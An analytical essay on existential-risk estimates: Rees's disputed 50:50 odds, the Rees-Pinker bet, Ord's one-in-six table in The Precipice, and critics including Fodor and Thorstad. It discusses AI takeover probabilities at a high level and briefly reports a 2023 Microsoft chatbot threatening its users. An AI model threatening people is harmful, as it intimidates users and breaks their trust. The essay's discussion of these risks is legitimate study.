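The error appeared in print within a month of the book's publication. In May 2003, King told readers of *The Spectator* that "humankind" had no more than a 50-50 chance of lasting another hundred years. The philosopher A. C. Grayling made the same claim in his *Literary Review* piece, *Apocalypse Now* (Grayling), but added "at least without one or more major catastrophes", which is much closer to what Rees meant. The American publisher's description of *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003) also gives "humanity" a 50/50 chance. It mentions the book's success with reviewers, so the publisher probably wrote it too late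 to have misled the first reviewers.

Other early reviewers reported the estimate correctly. New York Press's *Smile!*, for example, likened it to a slow coin toss for "our civilization". Gizmodo's *The Astronomer Royal tells io9 how he plans to save humanity* still repeated the mistake about a decade later, and in 2019 *The Economist* gave the estimate as a 50% "risk of human extinction by 2100". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees helped to found at Cambridge, reposted that passage under the title *The Economist* (CSER, 2019). A podcast summary on CSER's website has the same mistake.

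In the book, Rees follows the even odds almost at once with a warning that this century could decide whether the universe fills with life or stays empty. A hurried reader could mistakenly take the 50% as the odds for that outcome.

### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly liked the book but doubted the even odds. In his review for *The Independent*, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* (Turney, 2003), Jon Turney called the odds "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork". He did not find that reassuring, because many of the dangers are very unlikely but would bring enormous losses, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. King advised readers to have a stiff drink ready, while Grayling found no scaremongering in the book.

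Tickell was the most sceptical. He pointed out that people have predicted the end of the world since biblical times, and he had more faith than Rees in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem. The failed prophecies are a reason to distrust prophets, but they are little evidence about technologies that did not exist when most of them were writing. Tickell also noted, less cheerfully, that of the 30 or so urban societies that have arisen since the last ice age, only the present one remains. He wanted more on natural hazards such as new diseases, and gave the example of SARS, a coronavirus spreading that year.

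Several reviewers were disappointed by Rees's remedies. Turney expected serious proposals after such frightening warnings, but found that cosmology gradually took over the book. Campbell also thought Rees was better at finding dangers than solutions, but wondered whether any solutions existed. Tickell doubted that anyone could control what scientists do in more than a few cases.

### The bet with Steven Pinker

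In 2002, Rees had made a checkable forecast on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020, and said he fervently hoped to lose. Turney and Campbell both reported that he staked $1,000 and predicted a million deaths, although "casualties" normally includes the sick and injured.

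Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a deadly germ. He added that when an extreme kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". That rule is reasonable for old dangers but weaker for a technology that has only recently become cheap. Rees replied that a long run of good years proves little when rare disasters cause most of the damage, much as one stock market crash can wipe out years of gains.

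Covid-19 deaths easily passed the bet's threshold. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, an article by the science writer Matt Ridley, counts half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and he and Pinker agree that Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The result therefore depended on whether the virus had jumped from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

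When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, so Pinker could have claimed victory, but he and Rees agreed by email to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory.

This test was easy to apply, but it measured what officials were willing to say. Ridley went through the list in *The Spectator* and found that most of the agencies had taken no position and that Public Health England no longer existed. On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters answering *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) gave the required statements a 1% chance. The question resolved as "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

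Neither man thinks that this answers the scientific question. Pinker told Ridley that he would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so although he won the bet, he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. Rees also thought that the odds had shifted towards a leak. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker called the original wager "too-vague-to-settle". Scientists who advised the World Health Organization reached a different view. In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 members of the advisory group report that they concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

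The bet is a poor test of the 50:50 estimate, because at a risk of 0.7% a year civilisation would still have an 88% chance of getting through the first 18 years. A loss would be stronger evidence that Rees misjudged the timing, since Turney reported that Rees expected to win.

### What Rees has said since

Rees returned to these dangers in *On the Future* (2018), which *The Economist* called more sanguine than the earlier book. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interviewer suggested that he had become more optimistic. Rees answered that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", but that civilisation would be lucky to avoid major setbacks. He had told Vision something very close to this about the first book. His view had hardly changed, but the change would seem dramatic to anyone who thought he had once put the risk of extinction at 50%.

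He still calls himself a "techno-optimist", according to CSER's *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, because he believes science can help people escape these dangers as well as create them. He has also helped turn the subject into an academic field. He founded CSER in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and co-edited a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023).

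In *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, Feder (August 2026) asked Rees for his worst nightmare. Rees named an engineered pandemic, as he might have done in 2003, and a breakdown of the global networks that carry electricity and the internet. He still worries about "a lone person in a lab", but he sounds less comfortable with intrusive surveillance as the remedy. Campbell had found him ready to contemplate it, but he now wonders how to remove the danger without it.

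## How did The Precipice arrive at one in six?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Martin Rees gave even odds, but on a lesser disaster, a setback as bad as a nuclear war, which humanity might recover from. Ord went through the dangers one at a time, gave each a probability and combined them. Fossils and astronomy support the smallest probabilities, but the largest, which make up nearly all of the total, are his own judgements.

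### The change in 1945

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes human history as a long growth in power. Farming, science and industry each allowed people to do more, and average life expectancy has risen from under 30 years to 72. The atomic bomb gave people the means to destroy themselves, and Ord argues that they have since threatened their own future more than nature has. He calls this period the Precipice. Raines (2020), in *How to avoid extinction*, dates its start to 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the bomb in New Mexico.

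Ord's main example of the danger is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American warships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain wanted to fire it, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the flotilla's three other submarines, their agreement would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, so his consent was also needed, and he refused.

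Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have ended in nuclear war at between 10 and 50%. He distinguishes this from the chance that humanity would have ended, and he puts the existential risk for the whole twentieth century at only about 1%. These figures imply that he thought civilisation would probably have recovered from a war in 1962. If the chance of war was 10%, the chance that such a war would have been an existential catastrophe can have been at most 10%, or the century's total would exceed 1%. If the chance of war was 50%, the limit is 2%.

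Ord expects the risk to keep rising as long as technology improves faster than people's wisdom and institutions. At one in six per century, humanity would have a 48% chance of lasting another four centuries. He concludes that the Precipice must be short, because either people will reduce the risk or a catastrophe will end the period. This conclusion depends on the risk being high. In an interview the week the book was published, Ord accepted that the period could last a very long time if the risk were only 1% a century (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*).

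### Reasons to protect the future

Ord gives five moral arguments for reducing existential risk, and only the second is the one he learned from Parfit:

- A catastrophe would kill or harm people who are alive now.
- It would also prevent trillions of good lives, along with the art and knowledge those people might have produced.
- Past generations made sacrifices to build what people have today, and the living can repay them only by passing it on.
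- Humanity as a whole can be prudent or reckless, much as a person can, and it is behaving recklessly.
- Humans may be the only rational beings in the universe.

Ord hopes that people with very different moral views can accept at least one of these. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the agreement is narrower than it looks. Someone who believes that miserable lives make the world worse, but happy lives don't make it better, might prefer a peaceful extinction to a long future that contains both. Ord replies that nobody can be sure this view is right, and that humanity can reconsider if it survives but not if it goes extinct. The reviewer answers that survivors might be unable to reconsider either, since they could end up under a permanent tyranny. That seems a fair reply, though it is also a reason to work on preventing permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential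 catastrophe.

Ord then proposes that humanity first reach what he calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It could then begin a Long Reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best, and afterwards try to achieve that future, perhaps across the galaxy and over trillions of years. He considers only the first step urgent and says "the rest can wait". The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that philosophy can wait, because people have to decide now which risks to reduce first, and that decision depends partly on whether extinction is worse than a lasting tyranny.

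According to The New York Review of Books, Ord estimates that the world spends more than a hundred times as much on ice cream as on preventing technological self-destruction, and he suggests first raising spending on prevention to the same level.

### The table of estimates

Each figure in Ord's table is the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) stresses that disasters that kill billions without permanently ending civilisation are probably far more likely. Ord dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable, so if emissions this century guaranteed a collapse in 2300, he would count it in this century.

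| Risk | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
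| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

"Unaligned" artificial intelligence (AI) has goals that conflict with human interests. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, other environmental damage includes overpopulation, shortages of vital resources and the loss of species, and the other human-made risks are permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and extreme scientific experiments. Ord groups natural pandemics with the human-made risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread.

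### What survival shows about natural risks

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, its chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 500 million. The risk must therefore be much lower than 1%. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet, since people have been surviving those too.

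Human survival alone isn't enough evidence for a risk as low as one in 10,000 per century, because humans would have had a 37% chance of lasting this long even at a risk of one in 2,000. The fossils of other species narrow the range. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a risk of about one in 10,000 per century. *Homo erectus*, a close relative of modern humans, lasted almost twice as long.

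Scientists can also count asteroids directly. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers know of four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across that come near the Earth, and think they have found them all. In an average century, the chance of being hit by one that size is about one in 1.5 million. For the next hundred years it is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of these four and none will hit. Comets are harder to spot, which may be why Ord's combined figure is higher. He was surprised to learn that no known method for deflecting an asteroid would work on one of the largest.

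Ord acknowledges that the argument from survival applies best to extinction. Farming began only about 100 centuries ago, so the same reasoning could not rule out even a 1% chance per century that a natural disaster would bring down civilisation for good.

### Why the other figures are judgements

People have had nuclear weapons for less than a century and have never faced an AI more capable than themselves, so there is no long record from which to estimate these risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to "cordon off" his subjective estimates in this one table, and that he did not expect his pages on each risk to compel readers to accept the same numbers. He published the numbers anyway because readers could take a phrase like "a grave risk" to mean anything from 1 to 99%.

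Ord's reasoning about nuclear war, which The New York Review of Books goes through, mostly lowers the estimated risk. He estimates that the explosions and fires would kill 250 million people. The world's arsenals have the power of about 200,000 Hiroshima bombs, and the Hiroshima bomb killed 140,000 people. Multiplying those figures gives some 30 billion deaths, about four times the world's population, but most people don't live packed together in cities, and large bombs kill fewer people for their size than small ones. Killing everyone with fallout would take ten times as many weapons as exist. Nuclear winter is the main remaining threat, and he thinks countries such as New Zealand would probably come through it with their technology and institutions largely intact. This reasoning shows that an estimate of one in two would be absurd, but not that the risk is one in 1,000 rather than one in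 300.

Ord had expected to show that climate change could not be an existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. The worst possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming puts more water vapour into the air, the vapour causes more warming, and the oceans eventually boil away. Ord believes this is probably physically impossible, but some models allow a milder version with perhaps 40°C of warming.

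Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones because people could design a germ to kill. Evolution favours germs that spread, and a germ can often spread better if its host stays alive, but a weapons designer might want the host to die. Ord thought that states had the resources to make such a germ and that a few cults had the motive. He attributed little of the risk to scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because those viruses are still fairly similar to wild ones.

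Ord got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that somebody will create an AI more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and a 20% chance that people will permanently lose control of their future if that happens, which gives 10%. The first guess roughly follows surveys of AI researchers. He had much less evidence for the second, and he called it the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. Ord prefers to start from his overall impression and then adjust it, whereas a sceptic might start from a tiny probability and raise it only when hard evidence appears. The two methods can give very different answers when there is little evidence, and much of the later criticism of his estimate concerns this choice.

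### Combining the risks

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The four largest leave survival chances of 90%, 96.7%, 96.7% and 98%, and everything else together leaves 99.7%:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.82

This leaves a risk of about 18%, or one in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. Adding the rows gives 19%, which is slightly too high because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The assumption of independence has a limited effect, because the total can't be lower than the 10% for AI alone or higher than the sum of 19%, however the risks are related.

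Without AI, the total falls to 8.7%, about one in eleven. More than half of that comes from the rows for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks, which Ord could say least about. Removing those two rows and engineered pandemics as well lowers the total to about 0.3%. Nuclear war and climate change, the dangers most readers probably had in mind when they picked up the book, hardly affect the headline figure.

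Ord warns in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The true total would be about one in sixteen if all of them were three times too high, and 47% if all were three times too low.

Ord reached this total partly by assuming that governments and scientists will make substantial efforts as the dangers become obvious, perhaps after some frightening near misses. If they kept mostly ignoring the risks, he would put the total at about one in three. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one before anyone pulls the trigger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that one in three might be the better headline figure, because it is closer to the amount of risk that people could remove by acting. But that figure is for "business as usual", which he found hard to define. It means continuing with roughly today's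 level of concern, which is already more than nothing.

### Publication during the pandemic

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as Covid-19 spread through both countries. Ord had finished the text before the disease was known. The pandemic kept him from touring and took up newspaper space that might otherwise have gone to the book, but it also gave people a reason to read him. An extract about pandemics was the most-read article on the *Guardian*'s American site on launch day. Raines wrote in June that lockdown was "either a very good or a very bad time" to read the book.

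Covid-19 was not the kind of event that worried Ord most, though the timing made him seem prescient. His table gives natural pandemics one of its lowest risk estimates, and he never considered this one an existential risk. The New Yorker's *How close is humanity to edge* (2020) linked Covid-19 to existential risk using his phrase "warning shot", meaning a smaller disaster that might lead people to prevent a larger one. It also contrasted Ord, who is hopeful, with survivalists who seem to enjoy the thought of social collapse.

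Other reviews were warm too. In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, a review for *The Spectator*, Chivers (2020) called the book "splendid" and praised Ord for meeting objections in advance. Chivers had written a book on a similar topic, so he was perhaps easy to win over. He opened with a story from an appendix about an American officer on Okinawa who refused an order to launch nuclear missiles in 1962. He told it as fact, though it appears to depend on the word of one airman who claims to have been there. His main complaint was that Ord's remedies were sometimes "woolly", with a lot about prudence and little about how to get hundreds of governments to act on it.

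The New York Review of Books called *The Precipice* "in many ways an admirable book" in February 2021, but objected that Ord sets no limit on what people should sacrifice for the future. The reviewer supposed that each century is worth the same amount and that the risk stays at one in six per century. Humanity can then expect to last six centuries. Permanently halving the risk raises that to twelve, and removing every human-made risk raises it to 10,000. As the world becomes safer, each further cut in risk protects a longer future, so by this reasoning people seem obliged to make ever larger sacrifices.

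This depends heavily on the reduction being permanent. If people halve the risk for this century only, and it then returns to one in six, the expected future grows from six centuries to six and a half. The objection therefore applies mainly to Ord's goal of lasting security, and much less to a single treaty or research programme.

### Ord's revisions in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk to an effective altruism conference in February 2024, Ord went back over four of the risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard projections, and the United Nations' climate panel had narrowed its likely range for how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The range had gone from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. In the comments on the talk's online version, a reader pointed out that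 the panel now also expected serious harm at lower temperatures. This was accepted in a reply as "a serious negative update", though the reader still thought the lower chance of extreme warming would matter more.

Nuclear risk had risen. In the book, Ord had called a war between great powers this decade "almost unthinkable", but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since made one more likely. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear arms, had stopped funding it. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because existing arsenals seemed too small to end humanity, and he now expected them to grow.

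Ord found the picture on pandemics mixed. Drug companies had produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, although experts had generally expected it to take at least two. But Britain and the United States had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on viruses continued much as before. Ord described that research as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had concerned him most when he wrote the book. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 interview, in which he attributed little of the risk to it.

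Ord also saw mixed changes in the risk from AI. He had written the book with game-playing systems in mind, which pursue a goal against an opponent. The leading systems of 2024 were language models, which were not inherently agents and had learned a great deal about human values from human writing. He thought their abilities might level off near the human level, but he worried that the largest technology companies were now racing one another. His reassurances have dated quickly, since by late 2026 companies were routinely running language models as agents, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

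Ord gave no new numbers in the talk. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. A risk may therefore have to triple before its listed figure changes, so the nuclear figure stayed at one in 1,000 despite a war in Europe.

Ord was encouraged that governments had begun to discuss existential risk, and that a British prime minister had quoted the book at the United Nations. But the one-in-six figure already assumes that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the risk. Summits and new safety institutes are a reason to lower it only if they go beyond what he expected in 2020.

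## Does the one-in-six estimate survive its critics?

Ord's critics have shown that nobody can check his figure of one in six, and that altering two or three of the guesses behind it changes it greatly. They have not produced a better-supported figure. The most serious objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad, concerns the figure's implications. He argues that if the risk is that high, and stays high, preventing a catastrophe this century is worth far less than longtermists suppose.

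### A number nobody can check

Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, suspected Ord of choosing the figure to attract money. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) wrote that Ord "basically just pulled it out of a hat". One in six is memorable because it is the odds of Russian roulette. Torres thought it also hit a "sweet spot", alarming enough to interest governments and billionaires but not so alarming that people would give up. The futurist Bruce Tonn had put the chance of extinction at perhaps one in tens of millions or lower, and Torres doubted that anyone would fund research into a danger that small.

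This shows that the figure was convenient for Ord, but not that he chose it for that reason. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, so there were similar estimates in his field long before he wrote the book. People who attend such a conference probably worry about extinction more than most, so their answer does little to support the number. Ord also wrote that AI would still be a global priority if its risk were one in 100, which suggests he did not think his case needed a risk as high as one in ten.

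The data scientist Steven Stern agreed that one in six has the right psychological effect, but his main objection, in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023), was statistical. He used the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on one in six of the days she gave a one-in-six chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can test Ord's estimate this way. Stern thought the estimates could still be used to rank the dangers, though he would put AI much lower.

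Asteroids are one of the few dangers whose risk can be estimated by counting past events. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about one in 300 million. Ord's figure is 300 times higher, perhaps partly because he also counts comets and impacts that would end civilisation without killing everyone. Both figures are too small to noticeably affect his one-in-six total.

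Ord's defence is that words are vaguer than rough numbers and can also mislead. "Highly unlikely" suggests that a danger is small enough to ignore, which may be false when the danger is extinction. Numbers are also needed to compare two risks or add them up.

This is a good argument for publishing the table, but a weaker one for giving a single headline figure. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that readers should not treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, and adds that people may anchor on them anyway. At least one reviewer, Atkinson (2020), seems to have missed the warning and praised the "carefully computed risks" of *The Precipice* in the *Church Times*. Ord's own margin of error implies a range from about one in sixteen to nearly one in two. Readers would have been less likely to misread that range, though they would also have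 found it much harder to remember.

### Fodor's lower estimates

In *Critical review of The Precipice*, James Fodor (2020) tried to show that Ord's estimates for his two largest named risks are far too high. He split the danger from engineered pandemics into five steps and guessed the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Fodor's estimate |
|---|---|
| A germ that could kill everyone is biologically possible | 1% |
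| People become able to make it within a century | 10% |
| Somebody makes it and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |
| **All five** | **0.0002%** |

Fodor puts the risk at two in a million, against Ord's one in 30. His lowest estimate is for the first step. The deadliest disease he knew of that spreads readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of its victims. But a germ would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 7,000 people, which he took as the smallest population that could survive.

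He also argued that a change that helps a germ in one way tends to weaken it in another. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier reported a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Ord mentioned that the original strain killed an estimated 60% of the people who caught it, but none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's version through the air died. An attacker would also have to test a new germ on many people, in different climates, without anyone noticing.

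Fodor makes a fair case that this would be extremely difficult, but his 1% for the first step is hard to defend. Evolution does not favour germs that kill all their hosts, so the absence of such a germ in nature is weak evidence that nobody could design one. Governments, including the Soviet Union's, have also put great effort into indiscriminate biological weapons. Fodor estimated only the risk of extinction, while Ord also counts a collapse from which survivors never recover. Fodor thought such a collapse unlikely too, because the Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe without ending civilisation there.

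Fodor's estimate multiplies five guesses, which magnifies any error they share. If each guess is three times too low, the corrected estimate is 243 times higher, or about one in 2,000, which is still far below Ord's figure. Specialists cannot easily settle the disagreement in public, because a detailed account of what would work might help an attacker.

For AI, Fodor gave a 50% chance that somebody builds a system better than people at nearly everything within a century. He then put 10% on each of three further steps: that it gains the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that its control is permanent or kills everyone. Multiplied together, these give one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor argued that intelligence alone does not bring power, since Stalin and Hitler were not the greatest minds of their generation but rose by taking over existing institutions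 and winning people's loyalty. He also thought Ord had assumed a machine that pursues a fixed reward as far as it can, whereas people often settle for good enough.

A commenter on the review, whom another reader addresses as Rohin, put his own numbers into Fodor's steps and got about 1%. When he changed the scenario from one AI system taking over alone to many taking over together, he got 8%. With the same knowledge, he had moved most of the way to Ord's estimate by describing the catastrophe differently. Breaking a risk into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect, as Fodor says, but it can leave out other ways for the disaster to happen.

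### AI since 2020

Fodor's doubts about the technology look weak now. He wrote that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was tied to single tasks and did not generalise well. He also thought that a computer simulation of a whole human brain would probably come before general AI built by other means. But language models, which rely on deep learning, now work as agents and prove theorems.

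This has little effect on his estimate, because raising the first step from 50% to 100% only doubles the result, to one in 1,000. The same change adds much more to the estimate of Ord, who also started from 50%. If AI beyond the human level is now almost certain within a hundred years, and Ord's 20% chance of losing control still holds, his AI estimate doubles to one in five and his total rises to about 27%.

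The 20% may no longer hold, however, because Ord chose it with game-playing systems in mind. In his 2024 talk, he said that the difficulty with language models is now making them care about human values rather than teaching them what those values are. He also described a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023, though he thought it was playing a character rather than seeking revenge. Fodor was therefore right that Ord had relied on one kind of machine, although other kinds can misbehave too.

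Replacing two of Ord's figures with Fodor's lowers the total to about one in eighteen. Almost all of that comes from Ord's estimates for unforeseen and other human-made risks, which Fodor did not examine. At one in eighteen per century, humanity would have a 56% chance of surviving another thousand years, so even this lower figure would give some support to Ord's claim that the present level of risk cannot last.

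Much of the disagreement comes from the probability people start with. Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks*, questions even Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He points out that a probability can just as well be one in ten billion, or far less, and that most events pose no greater risk to humanity than that. This is a sensible starting point for an event picked at random, but Ord chose the dangers he assessed because there was some reason to think they could be disastrous.

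### Which risk comes first?

Some effective altruists accepted Ord's general approach but objected to how he compared the risks. A large risk deserves the most effort only if effort would reduce it, and Ord hardly tried to estimate how much it would. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, he recommends spending on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. But some are probably easier to reduce than others. Scientists understand fairly well how diseases spread, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy. They understand much less about how to control an AI more capable than themselves.

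Ord adds other considerations, such as how soon a disaster might come, whether there would be any warning, and whether it would make other disasters more likely. He does not explain how to weigh them, so a reader could follow the book and rank AI first because its probability is highest, or nuclear war first because it could happen tomorrow and would leave survivors more vulnerable to other disasters.

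One alternative is to spend less time estimating the risk and more on building resilience, through emergency food supplies, medicines and stores of knowledge that would help survivors of almost any disaster. These measures would help less against a hostile AI, which accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's estimate.

### Why a high risk can lower the stakes

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad starts from a simple model that Ord himself had discussed. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Multiplying each chance by *v* and adding them up gives the expected value of the future:

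*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At Ord's one in six, this comes to 5*v*. (The New York Review of Books got six centuries because its reviewer also counted the one in which the catastrophe happens.) If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries, they would be sure of this century, worth *v*, and would have a future worth 5*v* after it. The total would be 6*v*, a gain of only *v*.

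The gain from removing the risk is *v* whatever its size, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. At one in 1,000, the future is worth 999*v*, but there is little danger to remove, while at one in six the danger is large and the future is short. If people can only cut the risk by a fixed amount, the cut is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.1*v* when the risk is 1%, but only 0.006*v* when it is one in six.

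One century of human life is still enormously valuable, but far less valuable than the futures longtermists describe. Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at one in six, the same cut is worth about 600 lives. That could still be a bargain, depending on the cost, but a charity that hands out malaria nets might save more lives for the same money.

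Thorstad also tried assumptions more favorable to Ord. If the value of a century grows with the square of time and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about half of *v*.

The "time of perils", an idea from Carl Sagan, does restore the huge stakes. On this view, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Surviving this century then gives people a good chance of a very long future. The table uses Thorstad's formula and Ord's one in six to show the value of removing all of this century's risk.

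| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14*v* | 4*v* | 1*v* |
| 0.1% | 139*v* | 33*v* | 1*v* |
| 0.01% | 1,389*v* | 324*v* | 1.2*v* |

The stakes are very large only when the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Ord argues that the period must be short, but his argument works equally well if the period ends in extinction, so he needs a separate reason to expect safety.

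### Will the risk fall?

Ord's reason is that humanity may grow wiser, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about why this should happen or how much it would lower the risk. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as any of those countries. Thorstad concludes that unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever governs, which is much less than Ord needs. Covid-19 was discouraging too, since by Ord's 2024 account people united against it for a few months and then split along the usual political lines.

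Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments comes from a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. As people get richer, an extra purchase means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In the model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. But Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, while Ord worries mainly about new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also describes what societies should spend, but in practice each country would prefer to let others pay. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, adds that the result depends on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and quickly.

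Settling other planets would mostly protect against asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters, which account for very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth.

He leaves out the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by giving a single authority the power to control every other risk. This is a large omission because AI is also the biggest danger in Ord's table. Part of that danger might come only once, when people first build a machine more capable than themselves. But later machines could bring new dangers, and the single authority could become the permanent tyranny that Ord also fears.

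The time of perils is therefore possible but poorly supported. Ord's claim about the size of the stakes depends on it, but his claim that people should do more about these risks does not. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad agreed that preventing pandemics is well worth doing and credited effective altruists with warning about them before Covid-19. But he thought that fighting malaria might do more good if the vast future is left out.

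### Objections about values and politics

The New York Review of Books complained that Ord never properly explains why humanity's disappearance should matter to people alive today. He does offer reasons, including the danger to the living and a debt to past generations, but a reader who accepts only the first has no reason to value the distant future as highly as he does.

Atkinson, an assistant bishop in London, accepted Ord's account of the risks but objected to his remedies. He called the book's outlook a "materialistic utilitarianism" that leaves little room for sin, selfishness and oppressive social structures. He also pointed out that Ord calls for more wisdom without mentioning any wisdom traditions. The "utilitarianism" label is unfair, because several of the book's arguments do not depend on adding up happiness. The complaint about selfishness is stronger, because it gives another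 reason to doubt that humanity will mature as Ord hopes.

In *Defending the far future*, a review published by Australian Book Review, Sparrow contrasts the near-infinite future that Ord hopes for with the threats that science and technology have revealed or created. In the opening, he remarks that the pandemic had shown how badly people think about risk, especially small chances of disaster. This remark supports Ord's complaint that the world neglects such dangers, but it also applies to anyone who estimates them, including Ord.

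Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that campaigns about extinction from AI had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, and that governments had therefore failed to deal with fraud and fake pornography. Pierson was not convinced that extinction had crowded out other subjects, and pointed to the many academic jobs in AI ethics that have nothing to do with it.

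## What did What We Owe the Future argue, and where did reviewers object?

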